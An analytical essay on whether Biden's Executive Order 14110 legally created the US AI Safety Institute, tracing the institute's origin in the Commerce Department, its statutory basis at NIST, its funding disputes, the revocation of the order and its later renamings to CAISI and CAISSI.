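# The claim that Executive Order 14110 created the US AI Safety Institute

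## The order, the institute and the claim that links them

The US AI Safety Institute was a US government office that tested advanced AI models and wrote guidance on their risks. President Joe Biden's administration announced it on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence. An executive order is a written, signed instruction from the president to federal agencies. A later president can revoke it, as Donald Trump did with this one on 20 January 2025. The order's text does not mention such an institute, though many accounts credit the order with creating it.

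The order was the centrepiece of Biden's AI policy. Its text, titled *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. It set out eight principles and assigned tasks to agencies, many with deadlines. Much of the work on safety fell to the Commerce Department. Its secretary had to make companies report on how they trained, protected and tested the most powerful models, which for the time being meant chiefly those that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations to train. The secretary also had 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to produce several things through the department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), including guidelines for developing AI safely, benchmarks for auditing what models can do, and procedures for red-teaming, a structured search for a system's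 flaws.

NIST is a science agency that specialises in measurement. It develops definitions, test methods and technical standards that industry and other parts of government can use. It was working on AI well before the order. In January 2023 it released its AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST (2023) describes as a voluntary resource for organisations that want to manage the risks of their AI systems. An accompanying roadmap set out where methods for evaluating AI still fell short. *US AI Safety Institute Consortium*, a set of slides by Tabassi, NIST's chief AI adviser, also lists a resource centre, from March 2023, and a public working group on generative AI, from June. Biden's order therefore gave deadlines to an agency that already had an AI programme and a list of gaps to fill.

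The institute was to be part of NIST. According to the White House fact sheet *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), it would put the Framework into practice by writing guidelines and benchmarks for dangerous capabilities and by carrying out evaluations. It would also write technical guidance for regulators to use in rulemaking, on matters such as watermarking AI-generated content. The fact sheet lists no rules for the institute to enforce. In May 2024 the Department of Commerce gave it three goals: to advance the science of AI safety, spread its practice, and support the institutions and communities working on it. It stayed small, with about 30 employees in January 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025). In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it has since changed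 its name again. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

### How a federal office comes into being

To say that an order created an office is to say something about the office's legal origin. There are three main possibilities.

When Congress creates an office by statute, it is hard for a president to abolish that office alone. Congress created the Office of Economic Opportunity, an anti-poverty agency, this way. President Richard Nixon's administration tried to close it in 1973, but a federal court stopped the closure. The judge held that the official in charge of carrying out a programme for Congress had no power to discontinue it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (2025).

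The president can establish an office by executive order. John F. Kennedy created the Peace Corps this way, and until Congress authorized it in statute, a successor could have removed its legal basis by revoking the order. *Agencies by Presidential Design* (Howell and Lewis, 2002) reports that by the time Congress acted, the Corps had 362 employees in Washington and 600 volunteers at work in eight countries.

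The head of a department can also set up an office under existing law. In 1977 the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare established an Office of Human Development Services with no new statute or executive order. The Comptroller General, Congress's chief auditor, found the move lawful because the secretary could delegate work to subordinates and a general "housekeeping" statute lets department heads make regulations for running their departments. The Congressional Research Service notes that many offices inside agencies began this way.

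Creation by a department or agency head is also much more common than creation by executive order. Howell and Lewis counted 425 agencies created between 1946 and 1995. Statutes created 180 of them, orders of department or agency heads 172, and executive orders only 43. The other 30 came from reorganization plans, which presidents used to submit to Congress under a law that has since lapsed. The list was drawn from a government manual of the more important agencies, so it probably misses many small units inside bureaus, as the institute was. If anything, the figures therefore understate how often department heads create agencies. On these numbers, an executive order is not the most likely origin of a new office announced a few days after the order, though someone hearing the news may well assume it is.

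Congress did not create the institute. In June 2026 a House committee was still voting on a bill to put the office into law, as reported in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The remaining candidates are Biden's order and the Commerce Department. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that had campaigned for the institute, published *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next* in the week after Trump revoked the order. The piece describes the institute as "not a direct output" of the order and traces it to powers that Commerce had long held.

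Department heads work for the president, and Howell and Lewis point out that offices set up by department order still come into being under the White House's purview. The institute is a good example, since the Department of Commerce (2023) headed its announcement "At the Direction of President Biden". A president can give such direction in a meeting or a memo, and the resulting office is still legally the department's creation. "Biden created the institute" is therefore a safer claim than "Biden's executive order created the institute".

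### October 2023 to February 2024

Events in Britain partly explain the timing. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was to host an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and on 26 October he announced that Britain would found its own AI safety institute. The same day, Vice President Kamala Harris's press secretary announced that Harris would give a policy speech in London on 1 November and represent the United States at Bletchley Park on 2 November (Allen, 2023, *Statement by Press Secretary to the Vice President Kirsten Allen*).

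Biden signed the order on Monday 30 October. On Wednesday 1 November, the Federal Register published it and the administration announced the institute in two places.

Speaking at the US Embassy in London, Harris announced that she and Biden "have established" the institute, and said she would join Sunak's summit "tomorrow" (Harris, 2023, *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*). Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was already at the summit. In her prepared text, she welcomed the British institute and announced that the United States "will create its own", at NIST, "to fulfill priorities of the Executive Order" (Raimondo, 2023, *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*). She also announced a consortium of companies, universities and non-profits to work with the US institute, and promised a formal partnership with the British one.

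Raimondo did not follow her prepared remarks exactly. Sandle and Holton, reporting for Reuters, quoted her warning the audience that she would "almost certainly be calling on many of you" to join the consortium, a line that is not in the prepared text. Their report confirms her main points, the plan for an institute and the partnership with Britain. The phrase about the order's priorities comes from the prepared text, so it is good evidence of what the department meant to convey but slightly weaker evidence of what she said.

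People soon confused the two speeches. Infosecurity Magazine's *Biden-Harris Administration Launches US AI Safety Institute* places Harris's speech at Bletchley Park on 1 November, a day before she was due there. Even Harris (2024), in *Press Call by Vice President Harris on Artificial Intelligence*, recalled speaking "at the AI Safety Summit in London". The error is minor, but it obscures a suspicion some people held at the time. According to Reuters' *Vice President Harris calls for action on "full spectrum" of AI risks* (2023), some British executives and lawmakers suspected Washington of trying to overshadow Sunak's event, and guests at Harris's closed-door meeting at the embassy faced leaving Bletchley early. British officials denied any concern. Whatever the motive, the summit gave the administration a reason, unrelated to the order's text, to announce an institute that week.

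NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), the formal call for members issued on 2 November, invited organisations to send letters of interest and set 4 December as the earliest date for joint work. The notice had gone on file at 8:45 am on 1 November, so NIST had it ready by the day of the two speeches. It is hard to believe that anyone conceived the institute, planned it and drafted the notice in the two days after the signing. The administration probably prepared the order and the institute side by side.

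Three months later, on 7 February 2024, Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, as the institute's director and Elham Tabassi of NIST as its chief technology officer. The law firm Husch Blackwell's *NIST Introduces the Leaders of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* dates the announcement of the consortium's inaugural members to the following day. The Department of Commerce's release about the two appointments, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, states in one sentence that the institute "will be established" and in another that it "was established". The release gives no founding date, and 1 November 2023 is best described as the date the institute was announced.

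### Two readings of the claim

"The order created the institute" can mean two different things, and people who repeat it seldom indicate which they have in mind.

On the strict reading, the text of the order created the institute. Biden could have done this by establishing the office outright, as Kennedy did with the Peace Corps, or by instructing an official to establish it. He used the second method elsewhere in the order when he told the Secretary of Homeland Security to set up an advisory board on AI safety and security. AP's *Biden Administration Names Director Of New AI Safety Institute* (2024) makes the claim in this strict sense when it refers to the order as the one "that established the institute".

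On the loose reading, the administration set up the institute because of the order. Biden had given the Commerce Department a lot of work on testing and standards, and the department wanted an office to do it. This is a claim about motive, so it could be true even if the order didn't mention a new office.

The claim is false if read strictly. Biden addressed the order's instructions to the Secretary of Commerce and the director of NIST, who could have carried them all out with NIST's existing staff and divisions.

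The loose reading is largely right. The Department of Commerce announced that the institute would support the department's responsibilities under the order, and NIST called the institute and its consortium part of its response to the order. Kelly had also helped write the order. But the order was not the only cause. NIST had been asking for better ways to evaluate AI since January 2023, and Britain had just promised an institute of the same name. If the order and the institute were prepared together, it is also a little misleading to say that one caused the other, since both came out of a single policy and the order was made public first.

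The two readings differ most on what happens when a president revokes the order. If the order's text had created the institute, Trump's revocation in January 2025 should have removed its basis, and the office would have needed a new order or a statute to continue. If Commerce created it under its own powers, the revocation removed a list of tasks and much of the justification, but the office could stay open until the department received other instructions. ARI expected the second outcome but warned that an institute without its original rationale would face close scrutiny. The office was still operating in November 2026, although ABC News reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

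## What the order and the announcements say

The phrase "AI Safety Institute" does not appear in the order as printed in the Federal Register. The word "institute" appears in the names of NIST and the National Institutes of Health, and in passages on research institutes and on institutes for small businesses. "AI safety" appears separately, for instance in the heading above NIST's main tasks.

The order doesn't name the institute, but it could still have created it. A president can order an official to set up an office without naming it, as Biden did for the Energy Department in this order. The claim therefore depends on whether any passage creates an office at NIST or tells someone to create one.

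### The bodies Biden did create

The order itself created one body, the White House AI Council, which was to coordinate AI policy across the government. Section 12 begins with the words "There is established", so the council legally existed once Biden signed the order. The president's deputy chief of staff for policy chaired it, and its members were the holders of 28 listed posts, including the Secretary of Commerce.

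For the other new bodies, he told an official to act. The main ones were these:

| Body | Who had to set it up | Deadline | Section |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety and Security Board, an advisory committee on critical infrastructure | Secretary of Homeland Security | None | 4.3(a)(v) |
| At least four National AI Research Institutes, on top of the existing 25 | Director of the National Science Foundation | 540 days | 5.2(a)(iii) |
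| An office to coordinate AI development across Energy Department programmes and the 17 National Laboratories | Secretary of Energy | 180 days | 5.2(g)(v) |
| AI Task Force at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) | Secretary of HHS | 90 days | 8(b)(i) |
| AI safety programme to track clinical errors that AI causes in healthcare | Secretary of HHS | 365 days | 8(b)(iv) |
| Interagency council on the government's own use of AI | Director of the Office of Management and Budget | 60 days | 10.1(a) |
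| AI and Technology Talent Task Force | Deputy chief of staff for policy | 45 days | 10.2(b) |

The order also covers much smaller units, including a working group inside the Department of Transportation and another, made up of personnel and technical specialists, to help agencies hire people with AI skills.

The Energy Department's office is the closest parallel to the institute. Biden instructed the Secretary of Energy to "establish an office" for AI within the department and set a deadline. A similar instruction to the Secretary of Commerce would have made the claim about the institute true, but the order doesn't contain one.

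### What Biden asked of NIST

NIST's main assignment is in section 4.1(a). Biden addressed it to the Secretary of Commerce, "acting through" NIST's director, and required coordination with the Energy and Homeland Security departments. Everything in the section was due within 270 days.

The first part concerns guidelines for developing and deploying AI safely. NIST had to write a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework that covered generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content). It had to write another to the Secure Software Development Framework that covered generative AI and "dual-use foundation models". The order uses this term for large, general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, for example by helping a novice make a biological weapon. Finally, NIST had to launch "an initiative to create guidance and benchmarks"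 for testing what AI systems can do, above all where they could do harm, for example in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

The second part required NIST to set out red-teaming procedures for developers to use on their own models, and to develop or coordinate guidelines for assessing and managing the safety of dual-use models. NIST also had to work with the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation to help make testing environments, such as testbeds, available.

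NIST had other tasks under the order. Within 180 days it had to start working with industry on ways to screen purchases of synthetic DNA and similar molecules. Within a year it had to write guidelines on evaluating differential privacy, a mathematical method of sharing information about a group while limiting what anyone can learn about its members. It also had to produce tools to help agencies manage the risks of the AI they used. Companies developing AI had to report how their models performed in red-team tests based on NIST's guidance.

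Biden asked NIST for documents, tools, test environments and consultations with industry. He let the Commerce Department decide which unit should do the work.

### The best textual case for the claim

On a generous reading, two passages in the order could refer to the institute. Section 4.1(a) uses the word "initiative." In section 2(a), the first of his eight principles, Biden states that safe AI requires reliable evaluations, as well as "policies, institutions, and, as appropriate, other mechanisms" to test systems and reduce their risks before anyone uses them.

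The two passages fit together quite well. Biden declared that the country needs institutions to test AI, then ordered NIST to launch an initiative on testing AI. Two days later the White House announced an AI Safety Institute at NIST, included it in a list of "initiatives", and gave it the job of writing benchmarks for dangerous capabilities. On this reading, the institute is the initiative Biden ordered, under a new name.

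The consortium's founding notice gives the argument some support. Several items in NIST's list of the consortium's planned work closely follow section 4.1(a). They include benchmarks for capabilities that could cause harm, secure development practices for generative AI, testing environments and red-teaming. Whoever drafted the list probably had the order or a late draft of it.

Still, neither passage creates an office. Section 2 states policy principles that agencies must follow, where appropriate, when they carry out the actions ordered elsewhere in the document. Biden names no one to build the "institutions" and sets no deadline, and the word is broad enough to cover bodies that already existed, such as NIST.

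The word "initiative" is stronger support for the claim, because the order gives an official a duty and a deadline, but the duty is to start work on guidance and benchmarks. NIST could have complied in full without opening an institute, by having an existing division launch a benchmarking project by July 2024. Opening an institute that did no work on benchmarks would not have been enough. NIST was free to organise the work as it liked, and a few months before the order it had run a project on generative AI through a public working group.

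NIST drew the same distinction in its news release of 2 November 2023. It listed the benchmarking initiative among the tasks the order had given it, and described the institute and consortium as "central to those efforts", which makes them part of the means of carrying out the tasks.

### How officials described the institute

The administration's statements on 1 November differed on whether the institute existed yet. Harris told the audience in London that she and Biden "have established" it. The White House used "is establishing" in its fact sheet on the speech, and the U.S. Department of Commerce wrote in its own release that it "will establish" the institute. The department was still using both the past and the future tense in February 2024, so the verbs are weak evidence of whether the institute already existed.

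The way officials connected the institute to the order is more useful evidence. Harris described the order first and gave three examples of what it would lead to: a national programme for reporting unsafe uses of AI in hospitals, tools to help consumers recognise AI-generated content, and a requirement that developers submit safety test results. Biden assigned the hospital programme to HHS in section 8 of the order. Harris then said "In addition" and announced the institute. She therefore presented the hospital programme as a result of the order and the institute as an addition to it.

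The White House drew a similar line. It listed the institute first among "new U.S. initiatives" which, it wrote, "build upon" the order.

Neither phrase is strong evidence of the institute's legal origin. The next item in both the speech and the fact sheet is a draft policy on the government's own use of AI. Section 10.1(b) of the order had required guidance on that subject, so an item on the list of new initiatives could also be something the order required. Other items had little to do with the order, such as a declaration on military AI that dated from February and a pledge of more than $200 million by ten foundations. The list collected things for Harris to announce in Britain, and its compilers did not sort them by legal origin.

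The entries are a better guide. In the entry for the institute, the White House credits the Commerce Department and mentions NIST's risk framework, but not the order. In a later entry, on authenticating digital content, it credits the order by name with a commitment to develop guidelines. White House staff had good reason to advertise the order that week, so leaving it out of the institute's entry would have been odd if they thought the order had created the institute.

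The official wording that most supports the claim is Commerce's headline, "At the Direction of President Biden". The release does not identify the order as the source of that direction, though a reader could easily assume it was, because Harris called the order "a directive" in her speech that day. According to the release's first paragraph, the institute "will support the responsibilities assigned" to the department under the order, which describes the institute's purpose.

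NIST describes the institute as part of its response to the order. This fits both the loose and the strict reading, because an agency can respond to an order by doing what it requires or by taking further steps that help.

When the Department of Commerce announced the institute's first leaders in February 2024, it wrote that the institute was established at Biden's direction to support the department's duties under the order. In the same release, Kelly, the new director, called those duties the institute's "first priority", but added that she wanted to build "a long-term asset for the country and the world". She evidently intended the institute to continue after NIST had finished the order's tasks.

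Later statements linked the institute to the order slightly less closely. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, from April 2024, repeats the February sentence but adds the word "including": Biden directed the institute's creation "including to support" the duties under the order. This makes the order's tasks one purpose among others, so it is harder to read Biden's direction as the order itself. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, from August, says the institute "was established following" the order, a phrase that gives only the sequence of events. None of these statements, from November 2023 to August 2024, says that the order itself established the institute.

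### The missing founding document

If the executive order did not create the institute, a department organization order might have, since that is the Commerce Department's standard form for this purpose. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Primary Directives System* (2014), the department uses these orders to establish or abolish offices and to set the internal structure of its agencies. An agency such as NIST normally has two. The secretary signs the first, which sets out the agency's powers. The responsible senior official signs the second, which covers its internal structure, and the department's chief financial officer countersigns it.

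NIST's two current orders predate the institute. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2016) covers the director's powers. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2020) covers the structure and is a good example of how an order formally sets up an office. Its opening section "Establishes the Office of Advanced Manufacturing" and, in the next line, abolishes a nanotechnology centre as a separate unit.

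The AI Safety Institute seems to have no such line. The list of orders on the U.S. Department of Commerce's website, *Department Organizational Orders*, still has only the 2016 and 2020 entries for NIST. It includes orders for other parts of the department from 2024 and January 2025, so the department was still updating the list after the institute opened.

It is a little surprising that the institute does not appear in NIST's official structure, since by April 2024 Raimondo had personally named seven people to its leadership, including a chief vision officer and a head of international engagement. But its absence does not mean that anyone broke the rules. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Mission and Organization of the Department of Commerce* (2012) states only that the secretary "normally" uses organization orders, and only for the department's principal components. NIST's 2020 order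 describes laboratories and central offices but does not list the divisions inside them. NIST may have regarded the institute as a unit at that lower level, or as too new to include in the structure.

The Federal Register has a founding notice for the AI Safety Institute Consortium, but not for the institute. In that notice, published on 2 November 2023, NIST said it "is establishing" the consortium, and NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* still cites the notice for the consortium's formation. The notice mentions the institute only in the consortium's name and in web addresses. NIST had a practical reason to publish a notice about the consortium, since it was inviting outside organisations to join, but no such reason for an office of its own. NIST wrote that the project served the order's "priorities and taskings", but the line at the end that gives the notice's legal authority cites only statutes.

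Biden's "direction" to set up an institute is known only from the Commerce Department's own statements. No memorandum or letter from him telling Raimondo to do so has come to light.

The text of the order confirms that it did not create the institute. The case that Commerce created it is good but less direct. No founding document has turned up, so the case rests on press releases and on the department's general power to organise itself.

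The published texts also do not show what Biden, Raimondo and their staff agreed in private. The officials who wrote "initiative" into section 4.1(a) may already have had an institute in mind. Kelly worked on both the order and the institute, and in the February release Biden's chief economic adviser, Lael Brainard, called her "a key contributor to the design and implementation" of the order. The White House may also have kept the institute out of the order so that Harris would have something new to announce in London. Early drafts or minutes might settle this and could make the loose reading of the claim much stronger, but they could not support the strict reading, because a plan that the drafters left out of the signed text is not part of the order.

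## Legal basis, money and the revocation of the order

The institute had no statute of its own, so it had to rely on powers the Commerce Department already held. A department head can open an office only to do work that Congress has given the department. The institute's legality therefore depends on whether NIST had the authority to test AI models and write guidance on them before Biden signed the order.

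### NIST's powers over AI

NIST had held that authority since 1 January 2021, when Congress enacted its AI provision, 15 U.S.C. § 278h–1, as part of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. NIST's general functions are in 15 U.S.C. § 272.

Parts of the section are mandatory. NIST "shall" advance standards, guidelines and methods for AI. Congress also gave it two years to work on a voluntary risk management framework, and that work led to the framework of January 2023.

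The parts closest to the institute's work are optional. The director "may" support research and best practices on the "safety and robustness" of AI systems, including how well they withstand attacks. The list also includes auditing methods, safety benchmarks and any other area the director considers critical to trustworthy AI. In August 2022 Congress added a power to set up testbeds, including testbeds for finding weaknesses that could make a system fail. The director may also enter into contracts and cooperative research arrangements, the kind of power NIST needed to sign testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024.

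The section covers nearly everything in the White House's description of the AI Safety Institute, but it doesn't mention the institute itself. The word "Institute" appears many times, but it means NIST. One clause lets the director "support one or more institutes", which refers to the National AI Research Institutes, the research partnerships that Biden wanted the National Science Foundation to expand.

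The section assigns the work to NIST and lets NIST and the department decide how to organise it. It also lets them stop much of the work. Congress required NIST to work on AI standards, but a director could probably end all testing of companies' models without breaking this law.

### The argument that the institute was unlawful

Paul Winfree, who directed budget policy in Trump's first White House, argued the opposite in National Review's *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency*. He wrote it in 2024, a week after AI companies had asked Congress to put the institute into law. He argued that the institute had no authorization from Congress to receive money "or even exist", and that Congress had never appropriated anything for it. In his view, the companies were asking Congress to approve an unlawful agency that they hoped to control.

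Winfree was right that no statute mentioned the institute, but his conclusion follows only if every federal office needs its own statute. The Comptroller General's 1977 finding contradicts that premise. Winfree also writes that Biden's order "established" the institute. That mistake helps his argument, because an office based only on an executive order is easier to attack than one based on section 278h-1.

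The institute was not the regulator he describes, which weakens his case. It issued no binding rules, and developers chose whether to let it test their models. An agency needs power from Congress to bind private companies, and Congress gave NIST no such power in section 278h-1, under which the standards and the risk framework are voluntary.

The funding question is harder to settle. Authorization, the legal permission to fund a programme, is separate from appropriation, which provides the money. Section 278h-1 authorized $64 million for NIST's AI work in fiscal 2021, rising to $85.18 million in fiscal 2024 and $93.7 million in fiscal 2025. Those sums covered everything NIST did under the section, and Congress still had to appropriate the money each year.

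The institute's fiscal 2024 funding is usually given as $10 million. The EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an entry in an unofficial wiki and so a weak source for a federal budget, lists this as the initial budget and dates it to March 2024, the month Congress passed the Commerce Department's funding for that year. If the entry refers to that year's appropriation, Winfree's statement that Congress had provided nothing was wrong when he made it.

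The evidence that Congress funded the office is better for fiscal 2026. Roll Call reports that Congress appropriated "up to $10 million" for the renamed centre. This came after Winfree's article, so it can't show that he was wrong in 2024, but it is no longer accurate to say that Congress has never funded the office. However, the appropriation provides money for only a year and doesn't establish the office in permanent law, and "up to" sets a maximum but no minimum.

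Winfree made two further accusations about money. He wrote that the institute had "diverted" $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to government computer systems. This is separate from the other $10 million. He also wrote that the institute "appears to be benefiting" from $337 million taken from a programme to bring broadband to rural homes. That is hard to believe as a description of the institute's own budget, since the sum is more than 30 times its reported annual funding. If either transfer broke the rules of the fund it came from, the spending would be unlawful, but Commerce could still have had the power to open the office.

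### Attempts to put the office into law

Two bills before Congress in 2024 would have given the institute a statutory basis. The Future of AI Innovation Act, in the Senate, would have authorized the institute, and the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, in the House, would have set up a centre at NIST with a similar job under a different name. Neither became law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

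Both chambers have tried again. The Future of AI Innovation Act of 2026, a Senate bill with a section on CAISI, is before Congress. The section falls under a title on voluntary standards and testing tools, so the bill's sponsors evidently do not want the centre to become a regulator either.

The House bill has gone further through committee. A June draft, the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would amend the 2020 AI law "to establish a center on artificial intelligence". That wording is consistent with the view that no statute had yet created this office, although drafters often use "establish" for offices that already operate. What appears to be a later version of the bill (House Science Committee, 2026) would give the Commerce Secretary three months to appoint a qualified director.

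The committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, though funding and staffing were still unsettled. The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored it, called that "insufficient" for the duties the bill would give the centre. He proposed an amendment to authorize $100 million a year, then withdrew it and admitted that nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

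No vote by the full House seems to have followed. Obernolte is also working with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, on a draft that would combine the centre's authorization with provisions overriding many state AI laws. That could help the authorization pass sooner, or draw it into a much more bitter dispute. As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed any of these bills, and the office still has no statute of its own.

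### The national security memorandum of October 2024

On 24 October 2024, almost a year after Harris announced the institute, Biden named it in a national security memorandum on AI. No earlier presidential directive is known to have named it.

The main passage is section 3.3. According to *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a summary by the law firm Covington, Biden directed the Commerce Department to set up voluntary, unclassified safety testing of the most advanced models before their release. The department was to do this through the institute, which would be the government's main point of contact with private AI developers. The institute also had 180 days to pursue preliminary tests of at least two such models. The news site FedScoop notes that the institute already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, so Biden was partly ordering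 it to do what it had already arranged.

The memorandum gave the institute duties, and it also links the institute to the order. Biden had called for a memorandum of this kind in section 4.8 of the order, and the Center for Health Security (2024), a research group at Johns Hopkins University, describes the October document as the fulfilment of that section. But by October 2024 the institute already had a director, staff and signed agreements, so the memorandum can't have created it.

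Some descriptions at the time could suggest otherwise. Fenwick's *White House Issues Memorandum on Fostering the Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness* (2024) refers to the institute's "coronation" as the main point of contact. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024) goes a little further with "formally authorizes". Both describe the institute's new role, and neither claims that Biden founded it that month. Still, "authorizes" is an unfortunate word, because a reader could take it to mean that the institute now had the legal authorization that only Congress can give, when a later president can withdraw a memorandum as easily as an order.

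The wording of section 3.3 also weakens one defence of the claim about the order, that presidents leave such details to their departments. Biden was willing to name a small office inside NIST when he wanted it to do something, but he had not done so in the order.

### The revocation as a test

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, along with dozens of Biden's other directives. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which directed his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind any action that conflicted with the new policy, as far as the law allowed.

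The review was necessary because revoking an order does not automatically undo what officials did under it. The guidelines NIST had published and the offices department heads had opened remained in place until someone decided otherwise. The review could still cover the institute, because NIST had called it part of its response to the order, and the October memorandum, which Biden had issued because of section 4.8.

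In February 2025, Kelly left and the press reported that NIST was about to dismiss many recently hired staff. The institute was barely a year old, and nearly everyone there was a recent hire. It lost staff over the following months, but the department kept it open.

The institute's survival is useful evidence that the order did not create it, though weaker evidence than it might seem. The clearest contrast is with the White House AI Council, which the order established and which lost its legal basis when Trump revoked the order. The institute continued under its old name for more than four months after the revocation, and there is no sign that the Commerce Department had to find a new legal basis for it.

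The AI Safety and Security Board at the Department of Homeland Security is a less clear comparison. It existed partly because of the order and partly because of the secretary's own action, so it could have outlasted the revocation. But it lost its members that same week, when the department dismissed everyone serving on its advisory committees. The dismissals included members of committees unrelated to AI, so they show little about the legal effect of revoking the order.

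The board shows that a body an official sets up on a president's instructions may continue after those instructions lapse. The institute's survival therefore shows that, unlike the council, it did not depend on the order staying in force. It does not rule out that Biden used the order to tell Raimondo to create the institute; only the text of the order does.

### From safety institute to CAISSI

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that he would "reform" the institute into CAISI. He needed no statute or executive order, which fits the view that the institute had always belonged to the department. The Department of Commerce's *AI Safety Institute*, a web page that collects its releases, introduces the change with "Under the direction of President Trump". The department's 2023 headline credited Biden in much the same words, so the phrase is no better evidence of an executive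 order in 2023 than in 2025.

The new name dropped the word "safety", but the work changed much less. FedScoop described the main role as "more or less the same", since the centre would still evaluate what AI systems can do and where they are vulnerable. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* said the centre would continue the institute's "core mission". MacKenzie wrote it for ARI, which supported the institute and had reason to stress continuity, but the centre's list of duties supports this view. SSTI, a non-profit that follows technology policy, summarised the list, which included guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, help with voluntary standards, and voluntary agreements with developers.

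Lutnick also kept the role that Biden had given the institute in October 2024. The centre would be "industry's primary point of contact" in the government, almost the same phrase Biden had used in his memorandum. NIST now attributes this role to Lutnick's designation and does not mention Biden. It also lists seventeen tasks that the centre received under Trump's AI Action Plan, from measurement science to national security evaluations. The centre has since signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated earlier ones to match its new instructions.

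The centre's position is still insecure. ABC News reports that a new director arrived in April 2026 and was fired within days, and that the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. In August members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing its reports on how particular AI systems perform. However, NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on the centre's draft guidance about evaluating "uplift", meaning how much AI increases what a person can do.

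Control over the office may be shifting as well. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that this will let politics or the technology industry influence the centre's findings. Others think closer ties to Trump could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. No statute gives the centre a fixed place in the government that would prevent this arrangement.

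Trump has also given some testing work to other agencies. On 2 June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It encourages developers to give the government access to advanced models 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). NIST helps set up the order's classified evaluations, but the National Security Agency has a lead role in them.

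The centre's latest name does come from an executive order. On 29 September 2026 Trump told the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the centre became CAISSI. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the instruction applies to websites, reports, policy papers and other "non-statutory documents". If Congress had written the centre's name into law, Trump could not have changed its legal name by executive order.

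## How the order and the institute came to be merged

The mistake dates from 1 November 2023, the day the institute was announced. A notice published that day by the law firm Akin Gump, *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), described the institute as "one of Commerce's responsibilities listed in" Biden's order.

MeriTalk, a government technology news site, covered the same announcement that day and correctly reported that the Commerce Department would establish the institute through NIST, and that the institute would "support the responsibilities assigned" to the department under the order. Both accounts probably drew on the department's release, but Akin Gump mistakenly described the institute as one of those responsibilities.

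The examples in this section come from web searches for accounts of the institute's founding. They are not a random sample, so the number of each kind does not indicate how common the mistake is.

### Wrong, loose and accurate accounts

Accounts that say the order itself established the institute are wrong, and those that say only that it caused the institute's creation are imprecise. Accurate accounts credit the Commerce Department or the administration with creating the institute, or give only the sequence of events.

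NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*, from late 2024, wrongly reported that Biden created the institute "by an executive order." It also said that Trump's promise to repeal the order could put the institute in jeopardy. The worry was reasonable, but the repeal alone could not close the institute. The article was about bills to make the institute permanent, which mattered because without a statute, a new Commerce Secretary could close or remake the office whatever happened to the order.

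MRC Free Speech America (2025), a campaign group that accuses Google's AI of censoring conservatives, made a subtler mistake when it wrote that Raimondo created the institute using "the authority delegated to her under the order". Raimondo did create the institute, and Biden had given her tasks, but her power to open an office for them came from laws Congress had already passed. The group was writing in March 2025, seven weeks after the order was revoked, when the institute was still open.

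AP's report on Kelly's appointment, which credited the order with establishing the institute, is wrong in the same way as NOTUS.

Accounts that link the order and the institute more loosely are harder to fault. On the evening of the revocation, Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported that the order had "prompted the creation" of the institute, which is defensible because the order was one of the causes. An academic paper, *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), says NIST established the institute "in response to" the order, which is close to NIST's own description. But the paper dates the founding to January 2024, two months late, and says the institute has "members from academia, industry, and nonprofits", which describes the consortium.

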